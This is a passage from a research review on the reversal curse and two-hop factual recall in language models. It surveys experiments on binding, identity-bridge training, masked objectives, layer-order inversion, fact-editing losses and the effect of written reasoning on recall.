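To explain this, Lin, Fu and colleagues propose that models are biased toward starting recall from names. If a person's name always came last in training, the model has no description stored under it, so starting from the name does not retrieve one. To test this, they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. In the tests on the invented people, between 70% and 100% of these facts began with a name. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton,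 one of the wrong options, was the composer, and then chose him.

The bias was proposed to explain multiple-choice scores that were already known, though the written facts give it some separate support. It concerns which stored association a question triggers, not why a model stores only one, so it does not compete with the other explanations of reversal.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used the same invented people and also scored four candidate names, but they left the names out of the prompt and compared the probability of each as an answer. After fine-tuning on name-first facts, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored close to zero, far below chance. It always gave higher probabilities to names that other training texts had placed after a description. This supports the suspicion that such names biased the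 comparison with random names in the original paper. The contrast with the multiple-choice results also suggests that a name must be in the prompt to be useful, although the two studies used different models.

When the researchers put the whole training set in the prompt instead, Gemini reversed nearly every fact. Berglund and colleagues had shown this only for one fact at a time. Fine-tuning also worked when the researchers had a model write rephrasings and reversals of the training sentences and added these to the training set. Every account would predict this.

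Fine-tuning alone produced some reversal on one dataset, which used nonsense words to describe 110 categories of animals and objects and their properties. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts in the dataset helped. A model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can connect eagles with birds because both have wings, without reversing either statement. Tests on facts from a larger body of knowledge can therefore make a model look better at reversal than it is.

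### A model that learned to reverse

The strict versions of the directional and training-objective accounts both imply that a model cannot reverse a fact it has seen in only one order, however many other facts it has seen in both. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found a counterexample. They trained ordinary GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on random facts that used six pairs of inverse relations, such as "wife" and "husband". One group of 2,500 to 100,000 entities appeared in facts stated in both orders, so that the model could learn which relations are inverses. For a second group, three fifths as large, the model saw each fact in only one order, chosen at random, and was tested on the other.

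In this experiment, each entity was a single symbol with its own trainable embedding, rather than a name. Wang and Sun measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of a score that is 1 if the model ranks the right entity first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. Across four depths and four training set sizes, the results ranged from 0.81 to 0.975 and generally rose with the number of entities. Even one-layer networks scored between 0.82 and 0.96.

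Zhu and colleagues had proved in 2024 that a one-layer transformer cannot do this. Their theorem still holds, but its assumptions do not fit Wang and Sun's experiment. In the theorem, the entity named in the reverse query never came first in any training text, so its row of weights stayed at zero. Wang and Sun chose the order of each test fact at random. If every entity had one partner per relation, the entity named in a test query had a 31 in 32 chance of coming first in at least one of its other five facts. Training had therefore changed its weights, though never toward the answer in the test. The theorem also gives each entity a separate row, so learning about one pair cannot help with another. A network with adjustable embeddings can instead arrange them so that one rule works for all entities.

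The older experiments are harder to reconcile with the new result. Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer network had also failed, after seeing 140 pairs in both orders. On the same assumption about partners, Wang and Sun's smallest training set contained 7,500 such pairs. They also trained for three million updates on at least 512 facts each, or more than 1.5 billion facts counting repeats, compared with about a million for the earlier network. Repeating the same facts more often probably doesn't explain the different results, because Wang and Sun's training covered their largest set only 2,000 to 4,000 times, and the earlier network had made 3,000 passes over its own.

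Training on more examples of reversal is not enough either. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 single-token entities, along with the reverse of 19,800 of those facts. The models scored close to zero on the other 200 reversals, even though they could reverse facts given in the prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues used twenty pairs of relations, compared with Wang and Sun's six, and put random tokens around each fact. Wang and Sun trained their models to predict only the last entity of each fact and applied strong weight decay. In a 2024 study that Wang and Sun had also worked on, a transformer learned to answer two-hop questions only after very long training, and sooner with stronger weight decay. Reversal may be another skill that appears late. Changing the experimental conditions one at a time would show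 which one matters.

Whatever the reason, the success refutes the claim that left-to-right transformers can never learn to reverse facts. Neither strict account predicted it. The looser version of the training-objective account, in which practice can carry over to similar cases, is consistent with the result but did not predict it either.

### The binding account

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a name of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Accuracy on reverse queries fell to 0.0%, whatever the network's depth. They conclude that transformers can learn the rule of reversal and can tell which entity a name refers to, but do not represent each entity consistently or keep it separate from the others. They relate these two failures, inconsistency and entanglement, to the binding problem in cognitive science, which asks how a brain or network combines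 scattered information into a single object.

Inconsistency means that the model represents the same entity in two unconnected ways. The lower layers build one representation of Daphne Barrington at the end of her name when the model reads it, and the upper layers build another when the model is about to write it. Ordinary training does not require the two to match. If they don't, the network represents "Barrington directed 'Journey'" and "'Journey' was directed by Barrington" as involving four different entities, and nothing links the two sentences.

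This is close to what Grosse and colleagues proposed in 2023, when they attributed the effect of word order to the different roles of lower and upper layers. It is even closer to what Balesni and colleagues suggested about two-hop questions in November 2024, that the internal state that produces a name may not work for looking up facts about it. Wang and Sun do not cite the Balesni paper. The same mismatch would obstruct both tasks, so the binding account can explain two-hop failure without a new assumption. This does not count as a prediction, because both researchers already knew that failure well, and they did not test two-hop questions in this paper.

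Entanglement concerns different entities with similar names. Suppose that a layer represents one entity by the vector a = Σ αᵢvᵢ and another by b = Σ βᵢvᵢ. Here αᵢ and βᵢ are how strongly each name activates unit i of the layer, and vᵢ is the vector of weights that the unit contributes. Training cannot change a directly. It can only change the shared vectors vᵢ. If L is the loss and η the step size, an update that involves both entities changes the first by

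Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b.

The first term moves a in the direction that would reduce the loss. The second moves a in the direction that would reduce the loss for b, by an amount that depends on how much the two names activate the same units. Suppose "Daphne Barrington" activates units 1 and 2 and "Daphne Hawthorne" activates units 2 and 3, all with strength 1. Then ‖α‖² = 2 and α·β = 1, so whatever the model learns about Hawthorne also shifts its representation of Barrington, half as strongly as what it learns about Barrington does. The formula treats the activations as fixed and covers only one layer, but Wang and Sun expect the distortion to build up over many layers.

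### Tests of the binding account

If inconsistency is to blame, forcing the two representations to match should make reversal possible. Wang and Sun did this with a design based on the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. It works as follows:

1. A recognition module turns each name into a single vector.
2. A semantic module reads the vectors for the first entity and the relation, and predicts the vector of the missing entity.
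3. Training moves the prediction toward the vector that the recognition module produces for the right entity, and away from the vectors of other entities in the same batch.

An entity now has the same vector whether the model reads it or predicts it. These are the mean reciprocal ranks on reverse queries for networks of different depths:

| Semantic layers per recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
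|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

A score of 0.864 means the right entity ranked first in at least 73% of cases, since any other rank scores at most 0.5. Ordinary training had given 0.0% accuracy with the same kind of names.

The decline with depth fits the idea that entanglement builds up over layers. Scores also fell as more entities shared each name token, and some deeper networks dropped to near zero when twenty entities shared each one. Widening the network helped a little. A memory layer, which has very many units but activates only a few for each name, helped much more because it gives each name almost its own storage. But adding a memory layer to an ordinary transformer did not help, so separating the entities is useful only if each already has a consistent representation.

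This is good evidence for the binding account, because Wang and Sun derived each change from the explanation and the changes mostly worked. The main weakness is that the JEPA design also replaces the training objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of consistency. They also had to specify where in the network the entities' representations should be, which nobody can do for a model that reads ordinary text. A memory layer would do harm if one person had two names, because it would store that person as two people.

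They then applied the design to arithmetic. A model that has stored "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z" can work out that the sum is 8, but must then reverse "8 equals Z" to get "Z equals 8". Ordinary transformers failed to learn this, while the JEPA design with a memory layer reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.718. On larger problems, with up to 6,500 stored facts, the JEPA design did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of early 2025 that were given the facts in their prompts. The binding account of reversal thus led to a new kind of inference from stored facts and to a design change that made this inference succeed.

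### A remedy borrowed from two-hop recall

Research on two-hop questions also tested this idea. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, argue that two-hop recall fails because training never teaches the model that the bridge entity it produces from the first fact is the same as the one it reads in the second. They ran the first fact through a small GPT-2 model, copied the internal state that should represent the bridge entity, and inserted it into the second fact in place of the entity's name. The model completely failed to give the right answer.

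A proposed remedy, the identity bridge, adds training examples in which a bridge entity is both the input and the answer. Models otherwise trained only on single facts could then answer two-hop questions. Accuracy was close to 100% when each starting entity had one possible path, and fell steadily as the number of paths rose to nine. The strict directional account rules out this success, because no training text contained both the first entity and the answer.

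Lin, Chen and Xu found that the identity examples led the network to link the first entity directly to the answer, so the models did not necessarily take two steps. The internal state after the first fact came to resemble the bridge entity only with stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) later proved that identity examples are necessary for two-hop recall in a simplified model, because without them the representations of the first entity and the bridge entity stay nearly perpendicular.

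They also suggest that large models pick up something like an identity bridge in pretraining, since these models can repeat a word on request. But the ability to repeat a word cannot be sufficient, because GPT-4o can surely repeat an invented name, yet it failed Balesni and colleagues' questions about two invented facts. Copying a name from the prompt may use different parts of the network from recalling facts about it.

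Ma and colleagues adopted the identity bridge for reversal in February 2026. They credit the idea to the two-hop paper, whose first version, *Identity Bridge*, presented it as a remedy for two-hop failure in September 2025. In this case, an idea from work on two-hop recall led to progress on reversal. Lin, Chen and Xu do not cite Wang and Sun in the 2026 revision of their paper, so the two groups may have reached much the same diagnosis independently, one by studying reversal and the other by studying two-hop recall.

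In the one-layer transformer that Ma and colleagues study, the weights again form a table of scores from each input entity to each possible answer. If the facts are about married couples, for example, the table has four blocks: wives to husbands, husbands to wives, and each group to itself. Training only on facts that go from wives to husbands fills in the first block and leaves the second at zero, so every wife gets the same score on a reverse query.

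A table with one couple shows why identity examples change this. As in the earlier work by Huang and colleagues, training favors the table with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the data. If the data require only a 1 from Alice to Bob, the norm is lowest when the other three entries are zero. The identity examples also require a 1 from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob, so only the entry from Bob to Alice, u, is not fixed by the data. The norm is then lowest at u = 1, which is the reversed fact. Huang and colleagues' model inferred that Raul speaks French in the same way, with the same three entries filled in. Ma and colleagues proved that the two tasks are mathematically equivalent under certain assumptions about how the model represents relations.

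The result for a real language model is less clean. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples. Forward facts alone gave 0% on reverse queries, and so did adding plain identity examples such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The model succeeded only after the researchers rewrote the examples, so that it trained on three kinds of question:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Bob", repeated six times.
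- "The wife of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Alice".
- "The name of Bob is?", with the answer "Bob".

The model now gave the right name about 50% of the time when asked "The wife of Bob is?". It did about as well on questions about parents and children.

The second question does much more than state that Alice is Alice. For every couple in the test, it shows the model that "wife" is the inverse of "husband" and makes it produce the name that the reverse query will ask for. The model must still infer that what holds for "Alice's husband" holds for Bob, which no training text states. The result therefore counts against the strict accounts, but it is weaker than the phrase "identity bridge" suggests.

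The binding account predicted some success of this kind, because the added examples connect different ways of referring to the same person. It also fits the drop in accuracy with longer names, from nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers to about 50% for names of two tokens and 10% for names of three. A common error was to answer "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife. The model could learn this shortcut from the second question by copying the name after "wife of".

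### What masked training stores

Models that learn by filling in hidden words do much better on reverse queries. The training-objective account attributes this to their practice at predicting a hidden A from B. Jeon and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because B is to the right of the hidden A in the training sentence but to the left of it in the reverse query.

Jeon and colleagues studied a one-layer masked diffusion model, in which a visible token B adds α × Y to the score of A at the hidden position. Y measures how strongly B supports A, regardless of where the two tokens are. The attention weight α measures how much the hidden position attends to B, and it depends on where the tokens are. Training on "___ is B" raises Y, which the reverse query also uses. They proved that a small gradient update on this shared part also lowers the loss on the reverse query.

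The theory implies that how a network encodes position should matter even if the objective stays the same. In a test on ten-token sequences, models trained only on the forward order reached at least 98% accuracy on forward queries with each of three encodings. On reverse queries, accuracy was 11.5% with absolute position embeddings, which mix a token's position into the information it supplies. It was 43.1% with rotary encoding (RoPE), which affects only attention, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention by distance. A left-to-right model scored 0% on reverse queries.

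The training-objective account does not predict these differences, because the training objective was the same in all three cases. The differences show that practice in predicting A from B is not sufficient, but they do not refute the account, since that practice is still necessary. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, the probability of the right answer to reverse queries also rose during training on forward facts alone, though it stayed lower than for forward queries.

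In 2026, Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether that practice was necessary. They trained BERT and a left-to-right model that reconstructed sentences from masked copies, but never hid the source entity, the A in "A is B". Accuracy on reverse queries fell to 0% on all three datasets. On the invented celebrities, it had been 86.4% for BERT and 45.0% for the left-to-right model. The training-objective account predicts this result, and the experiment is a severe test of it because the models still saw both entities together in every example.

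A further experiment tested the forward direction. A masked model was trained on sentences in which B always followed A and was never masked, then asked to complete "A is ___". It scored 0%, whereas an explanation based on word order would predict success. So for a masked model, word order matters less than which entity it was trained to predict from the other.

They also tested whether the successful models stored a fact once or twice. If a fact and its reverse shared one entry, the internal states just before the two answers should be closer to each other than to those for other facts, but they were not. A linear classifier also failed to find a characteristic step from a fact to its reverse. In the left-to-right model, it could not distinguish that step from a step to an unrelated fact. A nonlinear connection remains possible.

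After learning "femp are more dangerous than glon", the models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". So they had not simply learned that the two entities belong together, as Kassner and colleagues' BERT seems to have done in 2020. They could use a fact in both directions without confusing them, apparently by storing it twice.

The training-objective account would lead us to expect separate storage for each direction, since each needs its own training. Separate storage also agrees with Wang and Sun's claim that masking and reversed text get around the binding problem without solving it. The two accounts are therefore largely compatible. The training-objective account describes how a model can do without binding if it is trained in every direction, while the binding account describes what the model would need to do without that training.

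### From reversal to new failures

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues used the reversal curse to look for failures that nobody had reported. The name comes from experiments in the 1920s, in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze but went straight to them later, when they needed them. Lampinen and colleagues propose that neural networks lack this ability, because a network learns what its current task requires and often cannot use the rest of what it has seen for a different task.

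Their new test used 4,096 invented codebooks that each assigned an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. The model trained on every codebook's full list of assignments and on messages encoded with that codebook. For some codebooks, certain input symbols appeared in the list but never in a message. The model could recite the list and could encode those symbols when the list was in the prompt, but without the list its accuracy on them was close to chance.

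This test separates the accounts more sharply than another test of reversal could, because the symbol comes before its code in both the list and the message. The directional account therefore gives no reason to expect a failure. The binding account gives little, since the model reads the symbol and predicts the code in both tasks. The training-objective account does predict a failure, because the model had never been trained to produce those codes in a message. Similarly, agents that had to find objects in a maze were much worse at reaching objects that had never been their target in that maze, even though they had often passed them. Giving the models a relevant earlier example in the prompt improved performance on reversal, codebooks and mazes.

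Lampinen and colleagues also list two-hop questions among the failures their idea covers, but the evidence is mixed. Their own models could make some two-step inferences, and the chatbot experiment in *Taken out of context* had partly succeeded in 2023. They attribute such successes to simple associations between the facts. They say a model will fail when a new task is sufficiently different from the one it was trained on, but they don't define "sufficiently". Models can handle new wordings of a forward query, so the prediction for a given task depends on whether it counts as a new wording or a new task.

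## 2026: two-hop failures traced to how facts are written, and recall in current models

If the binding account is right, a model treats a name it reads and the same name it has to produce as unrelated, which should cause errors on two-hop questions as well as reverse queries. During 2026, researchers looked inside models that fail two-hop questions and found a mismatch of this kind. Most of them assumed that a model first finds the bridge entity in its lower layers, then uses it to look up the answer in higher ones. A paper from January showed that this assumption is unreliable for longer questions.

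### Answers that appear before the bridge

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answer questions that require two, three or four facts. They selected questions for which a model answered both the full question and all its component questions correctly. Like Biran and colleagues (2024), they copied internal states into a second prompt that led the model to describe them, and recorded the lowest layer at which each entity appeared in these descriptions.

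On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected. In Llama 3, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, at the end of the subject's name, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. Information in a transformer moves only upward through the layers, so an answer present at layer 4 cannot come from an entity the model identifies only at layer 5 or 6. The inversion is less clear in GPT-J, where the answer to four-hop questions appeared at layer 9.5 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.4.

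They suggest that the early layers at the end of a question retrieve whatever is associated with its words, including some likely answers, and that attention in the higher layers then selects among these. To test whether this early retrieval matters, they disturbed the internal states one position at a time. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the end of the question did more damage than disturbing the states at the subject's name. In Llama 3, the subject's name mattered much more. GPT-J, the weaker model, therefore seems to have relied more on loose association.

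The method can miss an entity if the second prompt does not bring it out, so some bridge entities may have been present earlier than the averages suggest. Still, a correct answer to a four-hop question is weak evidence that a model performed four lookups in a row. The older account still holds for two-hop questions, because Liu and colleagues found no inversion in them.

### Which of the two facts needs practice

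In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on 40,000 random facts. It eventually learned to combine two facts, but not if neither had appeared in a two-hop training question. In August 2026, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, by researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University, extended this experiment by testing separately whether each fact needed to appear in such questions. Their eight-layer network learned every individual fact. It could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions during training, though it needed longer training if the first fact had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

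To see why, they found that the network has identified the bridge entity at layer 5, and ran two tests there. The first was a patching test. The facts were random symbols, but as an illustration, suppose the question asks for the birthplace of the performer of "Imagine", so that the state at layer 5 represents John Lennon. The researchers replaced this state with the one the network forms when it completes a different fact whose answer is also Lennon, such as "Yoko Ono's husband is", and checked whether the network still gave the right birthplace.

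Early in training, the network's internal states for Lennon usually weren't interchangeable, because they differed depending on which fact led to him. Later they became interchangeable, and accuracy on two-hop questions rose at the same time. States from facts that had never been part of a two-hop question took longer to become interchangeable, which matches the delay seen when the first fact hadn't been practiced in such questions.

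The second test examined the upper layers by using a linear rule to predict the network's final state from its state at layer 5 for single facts. The rule was h₈ ≈ W h₅, where W is one fixed matrix for all facts. It worked almost perfectly on facts the researchers had not used to fit it. So the network has found the answer to a one-step question by layer 5, and the remaining layers only convert it into output. The rule worked much less well on two-hop questions, because the upper layers still have to combine the bridge entity with the second relation. Learning a fact only in isolation does not train those layers to do this.

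The linear rule describes what the upper layers do with single facts, but it does not prove that they could do nothing else. In a further experiment that provides better evidence, the researchers continued to train only the upper layers on the neglected single facts, presenting each fact as a pair of internal states instead of tokens. Accuracy rose substantially on the two-hop questions the model had previously failed, even though the training contained no two-hop questions.

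They also built a looped version, in which the top four layers have the same weights as the bottom four, so that the network in effect runs the same layers twice. These are its scores on the questions that the ordinary network could not answer:

| Looped network and data | Only the first fact practiced | Neither fact practiced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, random symbols | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, random symbols | 83% | 54% |
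| GPT-style, Wikidata facts in plain language | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata facts in plain language | 74% | 62% |

This is a large improvement, but some errors remain. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) mentions work by Fu and colleagues that found a further bottleneck in how looped transformers represent entities, which may explain some of these errors.

The researchers then compared the layer-5 state that represents the bridge entity with the layer-1 state formed when the network reads that entity's own token. The cosine similarity between the two was −0.003 in the ordinary network, meaning they were essentially unrelated, and 0.81 in the looped network.

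Grosse and colleagues' 2023 explanation of the reversal curse implied that a network with shared layers should do better on both reverse queries and two-hop questions. These results support the implication for two-hop questions, as did Wang and colleagues' earlier trial of shared weights. The looped network answered no reverse queries, so the implication for those is still open.

### The same failure in biographies

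Two months earlier, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, had found a similar limit in ordinary sentences. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, following Allen-Zhu and Li's design, and gave each person a friend and an enemy. A GPT-2 model trained on these biographies correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of questions such as when someone's closest friend was born.

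For some of the people, Karmim and colleagues added texts that joined two facts. The best mixture of formats raised accuracy on two-hop questions about these people to 76%, even for those who weren't in the fine-tuning questions. For people who appeared only in plain biographies, accuracy never rose above 2%. The 76% may overstate what the model learned, because the added texts could have taught it the joined facts directly. Karmim and colleagues suspect that it learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

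All the added texts gave the friend's birthday, but only some named the friend. Karmim and colleagues had thought that naming the friend might make the bridge entity easier to retrieve. Used alone, the texts with the name left accuracy at 2%, while those without it raised accuracy to 54%. The strict directional account doesn't explain the difference, since both kinds of text connect the first person with the date. The training-objective account explains it, because when the text includes the friend's name, the model can predict the birthday from that name, as it already could, and never has to predict the birthday without it.

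Balesni and colleagues had done better than chance when both facts appeared in one document, though with larger models pretrained on much of the web. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about people only if those people appeared in two-hop texts during pretraining. That is too strong as a general rule, because the extra training of the upper layers improved results without any two-hop text.

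### Facts that a model can state but not use

Fine-tuning produces a similar failure in larger models. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, traced it to a particular place in the network. In one example, a model is fine-tuned on a changed fact, that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. The model can then state her new citizenship, but when asked for the official language of the country where she holds citizenship, it answers "Latvia".

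The main test had 213 such questions, in which the first fact was new and the second was one the model already knew. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time and knew about 90% of the second facts. Shi then investigated in three stages.

Shi first looked for the layers where the second step picks up the bridge entity. The prompt described the entity, for example as "the country of citizenship of" some person. At the end of the description, Shi replaced the model's internal state with the one it forms when it processes the entity's name in a neutral sentence ("This is about Japan"). In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, replacing the state somewhere in layers 2 to 10 raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%, compared with 34% when the prompt named the entity. Replacements in late layers had no effect. To find where the model stops using the description, Shi blocked later positions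 from attending to it. Blocking from layer 24 onward preserved 99% of correct answers, while blocking from the early layers removed more than 40%. The model therefore begins to use the bridge entity by about layer 10 and has finished by layer 24.

Shi then measured the effect of fine-tuning in those layers, using the squared distance between the state at the end of the description and the state for reading the new entity, relative to the size of the latter. At layer 24, this distance was 0.70 before fine-tuning on the new fact and 0.79 afterward. Fine-tuning had taught the model to say "Latvia" without bringing the state at the end of "the country where Lipnitskaya holds citizenship" any closer to the state for Latvia in the layers where that similarity was needed. It had moved the state slightly away from the old country, since the new country was now the closer of the two in 38% of questions,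 up from 23%.

A distance like this might not affect the answer, so Shi also tried replacing the state. In fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, replacing it with the state the model produces when it reads the new entity raised accuracy on fill-in questions from 21–28% to about 55%. Using the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This suggests the model could still take the second step when given the right input.

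The third stage was to build the repair into training. Let h be the edited model's state at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of Lipnitskaya", and e the original model's state when it reads "Latvia" in the neutral sentence, both at layer 24. Shi added

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

to the usual loss, along with a similar term that keeps the descriptions of three other people's countries where they were. Both terms have a weight of 3. The method uses no two-hop questions. These are the shares of two-hop questions answered correctly:

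| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added loss | Same questions with the model's original facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 62% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38% | 78% | 61% |

The scoring accepts any answer that contains the right name. Under a stricter rule, the three figures for Qwen2.5-7B fall to 15%, 50% and 35%, in the same order.

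Surprisingly, a model can combine newly taught facts better than facts it had already learned. Shi proposes that the model stored many of the earlier facts only as answers to output. To test this, Shi retrained Qwen2.5-7B on facts it had already learned, using the added loss. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89% on questions that paired these facts with second steps absent from the retraining data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%.

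The most informative comparison changes only the target of the loss. When the loss pulled the description toward the vector that makes the model output the new entity's name, accuracy on the 213 questions was 22–23% across the three smaller models, lower than with plain fine-tuning. Using the vector for the name as an input token gave 25–27%. The loss worked only when the target was the model's state as it reads the entity in context. Balesni and colleagues tried two similar losses in 2024 with little success, and the comparison suggests that their approach was sound but used the wrong targets.

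After an edit with this method, Qwen2.5-7B got only 66% of the related facts it could recall before the edit right, such as other people's citizenship. The figure was 42% for ordinary fine-tuning and 98% for AlphaEdit, an editing method that writes a fact into the early layers at the subject's name, much as ROME does. AlphaEdit also scored 53% on the 213 questions, even though it does not target the bridge entity. However, when the edited fact was the second step, so that its subject did not appear in the question, AlphaEdit scored 9% on the same model. ROME's algebra explains this weakness, because the edit depends on a key that only the subject's name supplies.

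### How far this explains two-hop failure

Shi writes that the model's reasoning is intact and only the writing of the fact is wrong. The evidence supports this when the bridge entity is well known to the model, like a country. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* had reported that models sometimes combine one invented fact with one natural fact but fail with two invented ones. On the mixed version of that test, Shi raised Llama 3's accuracy from 17% to 49%, while a model that took the first step perfectly would have scored 67%. With two invented facts, the bridge entity might be a person called Hay who appears in only a few sentences the model has seen, and it is unclear whether the model would have a useful state for reading that name.

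The way facts are written into a model's weights cannot be the whole problem either, if models also fail on facts given in the prompt. In November 2026, Allen-Zhu reported such a failure in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*. The prompt consisted of seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Guessing would score 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Other kinds of network did no better than guessing.

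Models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, but these models struggle to combine two facts without writing out intermediate steps, whether the facts are in the prompt or were learned in training. Poor storage can make this harder, but it explains only part of the failure.

### The same mismatch in reversal

Shi's diagnosis is nearly the same as the one Wang and Sun reached from studying reversal in 2025, which they called inconsistency. The similarity of −0.003 in the August paper directly measures such a mismatch. Wang and Sun's JEPA design, the looped network and Shi's loss all remedy it by forcing the two representations together.

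Shi's loss alone is unlikely to cure the reversal curse, though. It makes the representation of "the country of citizenship of Lipnitskaya" resemble that of Latvia, but a reverse query has to get from Latvia to her name, and the loss does nothing to connect those. Wang and Sun's models had also learned from other facts which relations are inverses, and consistent representations only allowed them to apply that knowledge to new entities.

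Shi's method might still improve the recipe that Ma and colleagues used in February 2026. One of their training questions was "The wife of Alice's husband is?", a two-hop question with Bob as the bridge entity and "Alice" as the answer. If "Alice's husband" produced the same internal state as "Bob", training on this question would amount to training on the reverse query, "The wife of Bob is?". Their model answered about half of the reverse queries, so perhaps the two states only partly matched. If the binding account is right, adding Shi's loss should raise that score.

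A model can also get around the problem by storing a fact twice, as Coda-Forno and colleagues found for reversal and Wang and colleagues for two-hop questions.

The two later papers both took their ideas from earlier work on two-hop questions, not from work on reversal. The August paper's references include *Taken out of context* but not the reversal curse paper, and Shi cites no study of reversal. Shi does cite the 2025 paper by Lin, Chen and Xu, which argued that two-hop recall requires the two representations of the bridge entity to match. The only link to reversal is that Balesni and Evans, who worked on the original reversal paper, suggested the mismatch as a cause of two-hop failure in 2024.

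This independence makes the results better evidence for the binding account, because Wang and Sun could not have fitted their account to them. The account implies that matching the representations should repair two-hop recall when the second fact is already in place. Balesni and colleagues' earlier suggestion implies the same, so Wang and Sun do not deserve sole credit.

### Reverse queries in leading models

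Most of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (February 2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested thirteen models on reverse questions about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest available. A direct question asks for the entity that comes second in the source text, and a reverse question asks for the one that comes first.

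They first checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text up to the missing entity and testing whether it could complete the text or identify the entity. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 passed this test for 95–98% of the facts. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about the facts it had stored. All but one of the thirteen models did worse on reverse questions.

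The nine-point gap is small compared with the complete failures of 2023, but the two results measure different things. Berglund and colleagues used invented facts that appeared in only one order, whereas GPT-5 may have been trained on many of the Wikipedia facts in both orders. The GPT-5 experiment therefore shows how often a leading model fails reverse queries about real facts, but not how it would handle a fact seen in only one order during training.

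The gap disappeared on multiple-choice questions, and nine of the models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models associate the two entities in both directions but fail to recall the association in one direction. This does not follow, because a model can check each option by forward recall. Such checking may also explain the high multiple-choice scores that Lin, Fu and colleagues reported in 2024.

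This benchmark covers only single facts, so it doesn't test two-hop questions or operations such as comparing two dates. Tests of those abilities in large models have to account for unreliable recall. *Composition Collapse* (2026) warns that the usual measure of the compositionality gap counts unstable recall of single facts as a failure to combine them. If a model recalls each of two facts 90% of the time, independently, it will answer only 81% of two-hop questions correctly, even if it combines the facts perfectly.

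### Why written reasoning helps

With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on direct questions and 19 points higher on reverse ones, which narrowed the gap between them from nine points to two. Most of the questions don't require multiple steps, so it is not obvious why writing out reasoning should help.

In March, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off and two sets of 1,000 mostly single-fact questions. Reasoning helped all three models, but it did not help more on questions that required several steps. The researchers identified two causes of the improvement in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

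One is extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on the first set still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, close to the 27.9% with real reasoning. On the second set it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%, compared with 56.9% with real reasoning. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse. When the model had up to 100 attempts at each question, no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

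The other cause is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. For example, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. To test this, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, while filler of similar length recovered much less. Priming works better when the facts are true. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of that difference arises because the model produces more false facts on hard questions, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers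 compared answers to the same question.

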